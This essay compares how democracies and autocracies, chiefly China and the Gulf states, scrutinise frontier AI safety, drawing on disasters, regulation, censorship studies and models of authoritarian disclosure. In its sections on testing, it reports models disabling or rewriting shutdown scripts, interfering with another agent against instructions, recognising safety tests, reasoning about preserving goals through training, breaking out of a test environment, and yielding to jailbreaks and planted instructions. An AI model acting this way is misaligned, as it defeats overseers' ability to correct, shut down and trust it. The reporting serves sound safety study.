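After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the planes keep flying. China's regulator grounded them on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed on March 13.

In 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit its Fukushima nuclear plant, which it had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The company asked for more research instead of building defences. It gave the regulator this estimate on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the plant, cut the power to its cooling systems and caused three reactors to melt down.

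Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an inspector named Kei Sugaoka told the government that the utility TEPCO had falsified safety records, and officials gave the company his name. The public did not learn of the falsification for two years. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament later called the 2011 Fukushima accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

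The open societies in these cases did little better than the Soviet Union at acting on private warnings, but they were quicker to explain publicly what had gone wrong.

| Disaster | Who knew of the hazard beforehand | First full official account that put the blame above the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Engineers at the reactor's designer | 7 months later |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet reactor designers and physicists | About 5 years later |
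| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO | 16 months later |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing and, after the first crash, the FAA | 18 months after the second crash, from a committee of Congress |
| Wuhan, 2019–20 | Doctors, laboratories and local officials | None that China has published |

Openness also distorts the record. Boeing's embarrassing internal messages are public because Congress demanded them, whereas equal carelessness at a Chinese manufacturer might leave no public trace. Western writers, however, tend to pick authoritarian cover-ups as examples.

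### Why Chinese airliners are safe

China's airlines had a dreadful safety record in the early 1990s, but they had no fatal airliner crash between August 2010 and March 2022, a period of about 100 million flying hours. Indonesia, a democracy since the late 1990s, had such poor aviation safety that the European Union banned all its airlines in 2007.

In *China Airborne* (2012), James Fallows describes how China improved its aviation safety with foreign help. American regulators and Boeing trained its officials, pilots and mechanics, and China modelled many of its rules on American ones. Chinese airlines mostly fly foreign aircraft certified by foreign regulators, and they need foreign governments' approval to fly abroad. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards and audits how well each country enforces them. China therefore benefited from scrutiny that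 its own government did not control.

China also collects safety information at home. In the late 1990s it began requiring airlines to analyse their flight data routinely, so that they could spot a bad landing even if no pilot mentioned it. In 2004 it set up a confidential reporting system, run by a university and modelled on one that NASA has run in the United States since 1976. Pilots can describe a mistake or a near miss without revealing their names to the public. The government takes almost no political risk by allowing a report about a confusing runway sign, because it helps other pilots and dissidents can't use it.

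The authorities return to secrecy when an accident becomes politically awkward. In March 2022 a China Eastern airliner dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had crashed it deliberately. Three years later, China had not published a final report.

### Rare disasters and repeated ones

Aviation is safe partly because the industry can learn from tens of millions of flights a year and from crews' constant reports of faults and near misses. Famines and floods also recur, so voters can compare how different governments respond. Sen himself called famine "in many ways, the easiest case to analyze".

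Frontier AI offers much less of this experience. Suppose developers have launched 20 models without a catastrophe, and each launch carried the same independent risk. Even if that risk were 14 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance that all 20 launches went safely, so the clean record would rule out only higher risks. By the same 5 percent standard, 100 million flying hours without a fatal crash rule out a risk above about 3 fatal crashes per 100 million hours.

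A country can't wait for voters to punish a government for the first AI catastrophe, so the incentive Sen described would have to work on smaller failures. There is fairly good evidence that this incentive improves relief after visible disasters, because Besley and Burgess could compare states under one constitution. The evidence that it helps prevent rare technological accidents is weaker, because wealth, state capacity and the choice of cases could explain much of the difference between regimes. China's airlines show that an autocracy can also learn from near misses, at least where the reports threaten nobody powerful and foreigners help set the rules.

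## Who scrutinises frontier AI in China and other autocracies?

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, must pass a government security review before they offer an AI chatbot to the public. But the compulsory part of the review mostly concerns political and other forbidden content. Work on catastrophic risk happens instead through voluntary standards, state research institutes and a few small testing groups.

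### What the state tests before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has required companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI added a security assessment. Both requirements apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". This phrase is close to Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's idea of a coordination good, so the regulator seems to choose AI services for review partly by how much they could help people organise.

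TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment in a 2024 standard, and a national standard with much the same requirements took effect in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. The rest cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model passes if at least 90 percent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 are acceptable.

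The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed at first, received no clear explanation, and took months to pass.

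A government can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally produces a forbidden sentence, but a 10 percent failure rate would be far too high for requests for help with a biological weapon. The 2024 standard tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test for these abilities, although the questions on terrorism may touch on weapons.

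The review mostly does not cover models that the public cannot use. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, the final version of the 2023 rules applied China's information controls only to output that the general public could see. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research without this review.

Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added the first mention of AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. They commit the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. But they add no binding duties, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing safety group Concordia AI.

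### The national safety framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, gives much more attention to catastrophic risk. It calls for research into shared norms for handling catastrophic AI risks, and its preface says self-improving AI could develop beyond human control. Its list of risks includes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or seize unauthorised permissions. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, and others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. The last description fits OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, though the framework names no company.

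The framework also covers political concerns. It classes "illegal information" as a safety risk alongside loss of control, and includes a complaint that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

Two CAC bodies helped draft the framework, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's official release announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment described the 2025 version as non-binding but a possible preview of later standards and regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws.

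### The Chinese case for this system

Chinese officials say that development and safety support each other and that the state should guide both. The framework puts innovation first but calls for a mix of government supervision, industry self-discipline and "social supervision" to manage the risks. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory praised the 2025 version for aiming to keep technology under human control. According to China Daily, Wang believes it protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

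President Xi Jinping made a similar case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for both open-source AI and "security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the speech was Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI in particular. DigiChina's contributors were unsure whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers do.

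The best argument for the Chinese approach is that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models and examine them. The framework criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. This is a fair description of the strongest American models. The framework also accepts the main drawback of open weights, which is that users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy.

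China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, an AI that obediently censors would be safe in the state's sense.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek

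In October and November 2026, two groups in Beijing published critical tests of models by DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers.

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. It took no money or free computing from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any customer. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent. In another test, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The researchers thought the model's drive to finish a task could override its caution. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls the report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

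DeepSeek itself paid for the other test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, which gave Concordia AI more freedom than METR had at Anthropic before October 2026. But Concordia AI had far less access than METR. It could only send the model questions and tasks and study the responses, and had no access to DeepSeek's training, internal records or staff.

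Concordia AI judged the model less dangerous than the best American and Chinese ones in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safeguards were weaker. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Determined attempts to get around its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails.

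The two groups tested different models in different ways, so their similar figures of 39 and 40 percent are partly a coincidence. Both warned that the models often seemed to recognise the tests, so the true rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also often seemed to recognise tests.

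These reports show that a Chinese group can publicly criticise a leading Chinese company over loss of control. But DeepSeek is a private company, and neither report criticised a government agency or its use of AI.

### State institutes and voluntary pledges

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the state's broadest programme of AI safety tests. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. Its earlier tests of coding models found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

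AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has also ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which deals with more ordinary problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

The government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The framework defines a "yellow line", an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a "red line", a level of danger at which development or release should stop. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including self-replication, scheming and collusion between AI systems, and found that none had crossed a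 red line. It also builds its own models, so it is less clearly an outsider than METR.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the CnAISDA network, which started in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. However, it leaves most testing to members such as the Shanghai laboratory.

| Body | Who funds or supervises it | What it has published about Chinese developers |
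|---|---|---|
| TC260 | The CAC guides its AI work | Standards and frameworks that name no companies |
| CAICT | The industry ministry | Benchmarks, and a finding that most coding models it tested had weak safeguards |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Government backing | Tests of named Chinese and American models, none of which crossed a red line |
| CnAISDA | A coalition of institutes close to the government | Mostly statements and advice |
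| Concordia AI | Says it takes no government money; DeepSeek paid for one assessment | Regular comparisons of named companies, and a critical assessment of DeepSeek |
| Fangcun AI | Took no money from DeepSeek for its test | A critical test of DeepSeek |

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance in which CAICT has a leading role. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more transparent. Thirteen companies later signed further commitments on AI agents. The signatories did not agree to let independent auditors see their internal evidence, and outsiders can check most of the promises only if the companies publish their results.

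### Published safety results

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the models had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model. Only nine had one by launch.

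The 3.6 percent figure exaggerates the secrecy around the newest systems, because the 857 models include early ones released before most companies anywhere published such tests, and probably many minor versions. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. Even so, with nine results published by the launch date, from nine companies over almost six years, customers and critics had very little to examine before they started using a model.

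Outside groups provide some scrutiny. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. The platform repeats the same tests over time, so readers can see whether a company's newer models are safer than its older ones. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

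Developers sometimes disclose the dangers of their own models. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic had handled Claude Mythos Preview similarly four months earlier, except that it never published the weights.

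### Reporting channels for employees

China has no whistleblower law specifically for AI workers, but its general rules are fairly broad. The Work Safety Law lets employees criticise and report safety problems, and forbids employers from cutting their pay or dismissing them for doing so. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to create whistleblower systems and to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. An insider could therefore qualify for reward and protection by reporting a danger that broke no law, whereas California's general whistleblower law does not cover such reports.

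These rules are weak because of who enforces them. The State Council's instruction guides officials and gives a dismissed engineer no clear right to sue. Lawmakers wrote the Work Safety Law with mines, factories and building sites in mind, and it is uncertain how a court would apply it to an AI laboratory. The CAC's own reporting centre deals mainly with illegal and harmful online content.

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example, whose managers switch off an AI agent's monitoring at night, worked in Beijing instead of California. The CAC's pre-release rules do not cover models the public never uses. The engineer could write to the industry ministry or the CAC and hope an official took an interest. If nobody did, the engineer could not safely go to a newspaper or a foreign safety group, because the authorities might treat the company's research as secret.

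China's state secrets law, which the legislature tightened in 2024, gives officials wide discretion over what counts as secret. It also restricts "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and that staff had been warned they might handle information that could count as state secrets. An engineer without a passport can't leave the country before doing what Coxon and Robinson did.

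A case at Alibaba shows how much the authorities want to hear about dangers before foreigners do. In November 2021 an engineer at its cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world. The engineer followed normal practice among security researchers and told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which allowed the foundation to repair the flaw. The next month the industry ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud company for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly. A rule from September 2021 also bars people from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. The rule would cover any AI flaw that counts as a software flaw.

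### Setting up an independent group

A Chinese equivalent of METR would find it hard to register as an ordinary nonprofit. Under China's rules on social organisations, a membership association generally needs a government-approved sponsor and at least 50 individual members or 30 member organisations before it can register. Officials can also reject an association because a similar one already exists in the area. Some purely scientific societies can register without a sponsor, but a group that wants to criticise companies and propose laws fits that exception poorly.

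Foreign money is harder still to use. Since 2017 the police have supervised foreign NGOs in mainland China. A foreign NGO must register an office, with a Chinese sponsor, or file each temporary activity. Chinese groups may not take its money for activities outside that system, so they would find it difficult to use foreign donors to copy METR's model of large donations with few conditions. Exchanges between universities come under separate rules, which helps to explain why so much joint work on AI safety is done through them.

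One way round these obstacles is to set up a company, which needs no sponsor. Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise and earns part of its income from consulting. Being a company gives it a legal footing, but its consulting means that the AI companies it scrutinises may also be its customers, just as debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, and nobody has published figures on how much money reaches independent researchers.

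### What Chinese experts can criticise

Chinese scientists speak openly about extreme risks from AI. Andrew Yao of CnAISDA signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be done safely. Chinese legal scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia AI briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026.

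Warnings of this kind are politically safe because the state's own framework contains similar ones. A critic would take a much greater risk by writing that a particular ministry had approved a dangerous model, or that the police or the army were using one carelessly. The published record cannot show how many Chinese experts keep such views to themselves. Fangcun's report helps show how much criticism is tolerated, since it names a national champion and describes its faults in some detail. If more groups publish similar work, and some of them criticise state-owned companies, there will be much stronger evidence that China tolerates technical criticism.

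### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Foreigners can test a Chinese model without China's permission once its weights are public. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers and published the results in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted.

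CAISI then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Later, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, but might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

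CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government wants American companies to win. Its DeepSeek report also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, so readers have reason to be cautious about which comparisons it chose. But Concordia AI, which has no loyalty to American companies, also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak against jailbreaks. Anyone can also download the same weights and repeat the tests, so a false accusation about an open model would be easier to expose than one about a closed model.

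Open weights also let outsiders read a model's full reasoning, which American companies often hide or summarise. In October 2026 the British safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

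### What foreign testers cannot see

Apollo's finding also shows the limits of this kind of test. Outsiders can see that GLM-5.3 reasons about its training, but they can't inspect the training itself. Z.ai's records might show when this behaviour first appeared, which tasks rewarded it and whether staff tried to remove it. Testers can't get this information from the weights, so they can describe the problem far better than they can explain it.

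Foreign laboratories also cannot tell how many AI agents DeepSeek uses in its own research, what permissions they have or who watches them. They cannot check whether thieves could steal a model before release, or whether an agent has ever escaped from a Chinese company's test environment. The break-in by OpenAI's agents was hard to keep secret because it involved another company, but an escape that stayed inside one company could remain unknown for years.

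Tests of released weights come too late to prevent the release. If testers find that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, the developer can improve the next version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Companies may also decide not to publish their most dangerous models. Z.ai's two-week delay was a sensible precaution, but during those weeks only the company and its chosen partners could examine the weights.

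Foreign testers also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish model weights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain these technologies, but not access through a developer's online interface. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. If they did, foreigners could still prompt the models, but they could no longer run them without the company's guardrails, examine their internal workings or test them without the company noticing.

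### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf monarchies have weaker models than China but a great deal of money and computing power. Their developers are also much closer to the rulers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. An Abu Dhabi government institute develops the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. Criticising Humain therefore comes close to criticising the future king, which is not true of criticising a private business such as DeepSeek.

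The law leaves little room for local critics in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which both ban political parties and independent trade unions. Under the UAE's 2021 cybercrime law, a person who spreads false news or rumours online faces at least a year in prison. Saudi Arabia passed a law in 2024 to protect people who report serious crimes to the authorities, but it does not protect someone who publicly reports a danger that is legal.

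Scrutiny of the Gulf's AI comes mostly from abroad. G42 signed the safety commitments that companies from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024, and in February 2025 it published a frontier safety framework with advice from two Western groups, METR and SaferAI. The framework provides for outside reviews, but G42 chooses the reviewers. Foreigners can also test the Gulf's open models, as they do China's. When G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released their K2 Think model in September 2025, a researcher at the security firm Adversa AI jailbroke it within hours by studying the reasoning it displayed.

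American companies are building large data centres in the Gulf, and some of the most capable models that run there will be American. Auditors in San Francisco may know how these models were trained and tested, but they would need the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre, talk to its staff or investigate an accident there.

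## Can an autocrat get the safety information without granting the freedoms?

China restricts the press and independent associations, yet some technical scrutiny of AI happens there. An autocrat could extend that scrutiny a long way without giving anyone more political freedom. The ruler could empower a secret inspectorate to enter any AI laboratory, read any document and question any engineer. Loyal scientists could design safety tests, automatic meters could record how much computing power each data centre uses, and employees could report dangers to a confidential office. Journalists could expose careless companies as long as they left the leadership alone.

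In some respects, a secret inspectorate would work better than what democracies have now. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to see internal documents, whereas the inspectorate could take what it wanted. Nobody would have to redact its reports, because competitors and terrorists would never read them. The ruler could also halt a dangerous project the same day, without a court case or a parliamentary vote.

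Autocrats have protected frank experts before. Early in 1949, Soviet officials planned a conference to condemn parts of modern physics as philosophically unsound. They dropped the plan, reportedly after Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, warned that nobody could build the bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

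### Why a ruler would want AI under control

A ruler has selfish reasons to fund control-oriented AI safety, which is work meant to keep AI systems obedient to whoever runs them. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators almost always end up short of information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. One reason is that a very capable general or police chief could become a rival. An AI system with a general's skill and no ambition would spare the ruler from choosing between competence and loyalty, but only if it really obeyed. A system that hid its abilities, resisted shutdown or secretly took orders from its programmers could be worse than a disloyal general, because copies of it might be running in every ministry.

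A frightened ruler would therefore fund much of the research that safety groups in democracies ask for, such as tests for deception, protection against theft and reliable ways to shut a system down. This is the best reason to doubt that autocracies will neglect the danger of AI escaping human control.

However, the ruler's interest covers only some of the catastrophic risks. It gives the ruler no reason to avoid using an obedient AI to kill people, and little reason to prevent accidents whose victims are foreigners or powerless citizens. Control-oriented safety could also create a new danger. In selectorate theory, a leader needs the support of a winning coalition, which includes the soldiers and police who could step aside during a revolt. If obedient machines did their work, that coalition could shrink to almost nobody, and people might never be able to remove the ruler.

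### Why some autocrats allow criticism

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin explained in 2009 why a dictator might want a fairly free press. A ruler cannot check every official's work and needs others to report which officials are failing. A secret service could do this, but the officials can bribe its agents. If a bad report would cost an official $1 million, the official can offer an agent up to that much for silence, and the ruler has to pay more for the truth. A free press is harder to buy because an official would have to bribe many newspapers at once, but it also helps citizens coordinate against the ruler.

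The choice depends on how much the ruler needs capable officials. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an early version of the paper, predicts less media freedom in countries rich in natural resources, where the ruler's income depends less on good administration. It reports this pattern both across countries and in data that track countries over time.

A secret AI inspectorate would face the same problem with bribes, since a leading AI company could offer inspectors a lot. The ruler could pay inspectors well, rotate them and have a second team repeat some of their tests, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The theory also suggests that the Gulf's oil-rich rulers have less reason than China's to tolerate a watchdog press. If AI came to supply most of a state's income, it could likewise give the ruler less reason to tolerate one.

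Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, models a government that lets journalists investigate low-level officials. Their reports improve local administration, which makes people more content. But if many reports appear at once, readers learn that discontent is widespread, and they may revolt together. The government therefore allows more reporting when society is calm and less when it is tense. In this model, the internet can also make newspapers less free, because the government may compensate for the spread of information it cannot control by restricting the reporting it can control.

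Maria Repnikova's book *Media Politics in China* describes how this worked in practice. According to Gardner's (2018) review, it draws on 120 interviews with journalists, officials and other experts, and studies coverage of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and of coal-mining disasters from 2004 to 2012. The authorities have since left investigative journalists much less room, especially after Xi Jinping took power in 2012. *Scaling Authoritarian Information Control*, which builds on Lorentzen's model, shows that control also tightens and loosens over shorter periods. In August 2019, for example, the authorities began a hundred-day ban on "overly entertaining" television shows to mark the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic.

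Scrutiny that the government allows only while society is calm is a poor safeguard against an AI catastrophe. A serious AI accident would make society tense, so the government would have the most reason to silence critics when the country most needed their advice.

### Disclosure as a threat to rivals

Lorentzen treats the risk of revolt as a drawback of openness, but a leader can also benefit from that risk. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018), in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?*, argue that some autocrats publish economic statistics partly to deter their own elites from attempting a coup. Public information helps citizens discover that others share their opinion of the government, which makes protest easier. A coup is a sign of weakness that may bring those citizens onto the streets, and a revolt could remove the plotters along with the leader.

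In the model, the leader takes a share λ of the regime's income (more than half), and the rival elite gets the rest. Publishing information creates a chance p that a revolt destroys the regime, and a coup multiplies that chance by ω. Leaving out an extra benefit that the model gives to a united regime, the elite can expect:

- (1 − p)(1 − λ) if it stays loyal
- (1 − ωp)λ if it removes the leader and takes the larger share.

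The elite stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which works out as:

p ≥ (2λ − 1) / (λ(ω + 1) − 1)

The leader publishes just enough to raise the chance of revolt to the level that keeps the elite loyal. If the leader takes 60 percent of the income and a coup would double the chance of revolt, that level is 25 percent. If a coup would triple the chance of revolt, it is 14 percent. Hollyer and his colleagues call this multiplier ω and treat a high value as a sign of an entrenched leader, whose removal would probably bring down the whole regime. Such a leader has less to fear from rivals and so discloses less.

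To measure disclosure, they checked which of 240 economic statistics each government supplied to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in disclosure went with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk of a coup. A new leader's risk of a coup in the first year was about 3.25 percent in autocracies at the 10th percentile of disclosure, compared with 1.75 percent at the 90th. These estimates come from fewer than 40 coups, and the true reduction in risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. In earlier work, the same researchers found that an equal increase in disclosure went with a 38 to 61 percent higher risk of a transition to democracy.

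This theory explains why autocrats sometimes disclose economic data, but it gives little reason to expect the same with AI. Economic statistics protect the leader from rivals because they make revolt easier. A secret audit of an AI model would have no such effect, and a published one would have it only if the public cared about the result. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* also finds that personalist and long-serving leaders are especially unlikely to disclose. These leaders face the fewest checks within their own governments, so their mistaken views about AI would be hard to correct.

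### What Chinese censors leave online

The best-known evidence that autocrats can separate useful criticism from dangerous organisation comes from two studies of Chinese censorship. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to collect posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before censors had read them, and then check which posts had disappeared. They gathered about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283 in detail.

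Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts, mostly within a day. King and colleagues identified 87 bursts of discussion and traced each to a real event. When the event involved protests, known organisers of protest or nationalist anger, the share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points over the topic's usual level. When the event was a government policy or ordinary news, the share fell slightly. During protests, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

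Two of the cases concern environmental safety. Discussion of new official rules on lead attracted no unusual censorship, but censors deleted many posts expressing collective anger at lead poisoning from battery factories. They also removed posts on a local website supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist. Chen had the central government's backing, but he had founded an environmental group with more than 400 members, and the censors probably objected to his ability to organise people rather than to his cause.

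The first study could not count posts that websites blocked before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 original posts in 2013. Each account wrote about a protest and another event, supporting the government on one and criticising it on the other. The researchers randomly chose the events and which of the two the account would be critical on. Posts about protests and similar events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Critical posts were no more likely to be censored than supportive ones, even when they named senior officials.

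Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu showed in 2017 that when censors leave public complaints online, the government can use them as a source of intelligence. They studied 13.2 billion posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found millions about protests and other sensitive subjects. Posts could help predict protests a day ahead and corruption charges against particular officials a year ahead.

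### When criticism itself is the target

Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the surviving criticism in King and colleagues' data came from people responding to official requests for comment on draft policies. Censors have little reason to delete opinions that the government asked for, so the data may overstate how free people are to criticise the government uninvited.

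*Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) argues that censors distinguish between complaints about a policy, which may leave the Communist Party's authority intact, and attacks on its right to rule, which undermine that authority even if nobody proposes a protest. An AI expert might therefore safely say that a company's tests were poor, but not that one-party rule makes such failures likely.

King and colleagues also found that censors heavily deleted criticism of censorship and of the people responsible for it. AI systems now help with censorship and surveillance, so an expert who exposed a serious fault in one of these systems would be criticising the censors.

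The two studies measured only what censors did to posts, not arrests or what people were too frightened to write. In September 2013, shortly after the experiment, China's highest court ruled that someone who posts a defamatory falsehood online could go to prison for up to three years if 5,000 people view it or 500 repost it. A warning about AI is most useful when many people read it, but under this rule a large readership increases the writer's risk of prison if a court decides the warning was false.

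*Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary about air pollution by the former state television reporter Chai Jing, shows how quickly official tolerance can end. The film blamed weak enforcement and state-owned oil companies. The environment minister praised it, and it drew well over 100 million views within days, but censors removed it about a week after its release. The government already knew most of what the film said, so censors probably removed it because of its huge audience.

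### Pollution monitors that officials cannot edit

China's air pollution monitors provide stronger evidence for the closed approach. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings and send them to Beijing. They could leave out the worst hours or record lower numbers, and their superiors' chances of promotion depended partly on the results. From 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings directly to Beijing and the public in real time.

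Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the readings just before and just after each city joined. Reported levels of PM10, a common type of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 percent of the later average and stayed higher. The stations kept the same PM10 equipment, and satellite measurements showed no sudden change in the air, so local officials had apparently been hiding about a third of the pollution.

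The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. Greenstone and colleagues had enough data to examine 74 cities separately, and found clear signs of underreporting in 33. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted places. After automation, people searched online much more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had led them to protect themselves too little.

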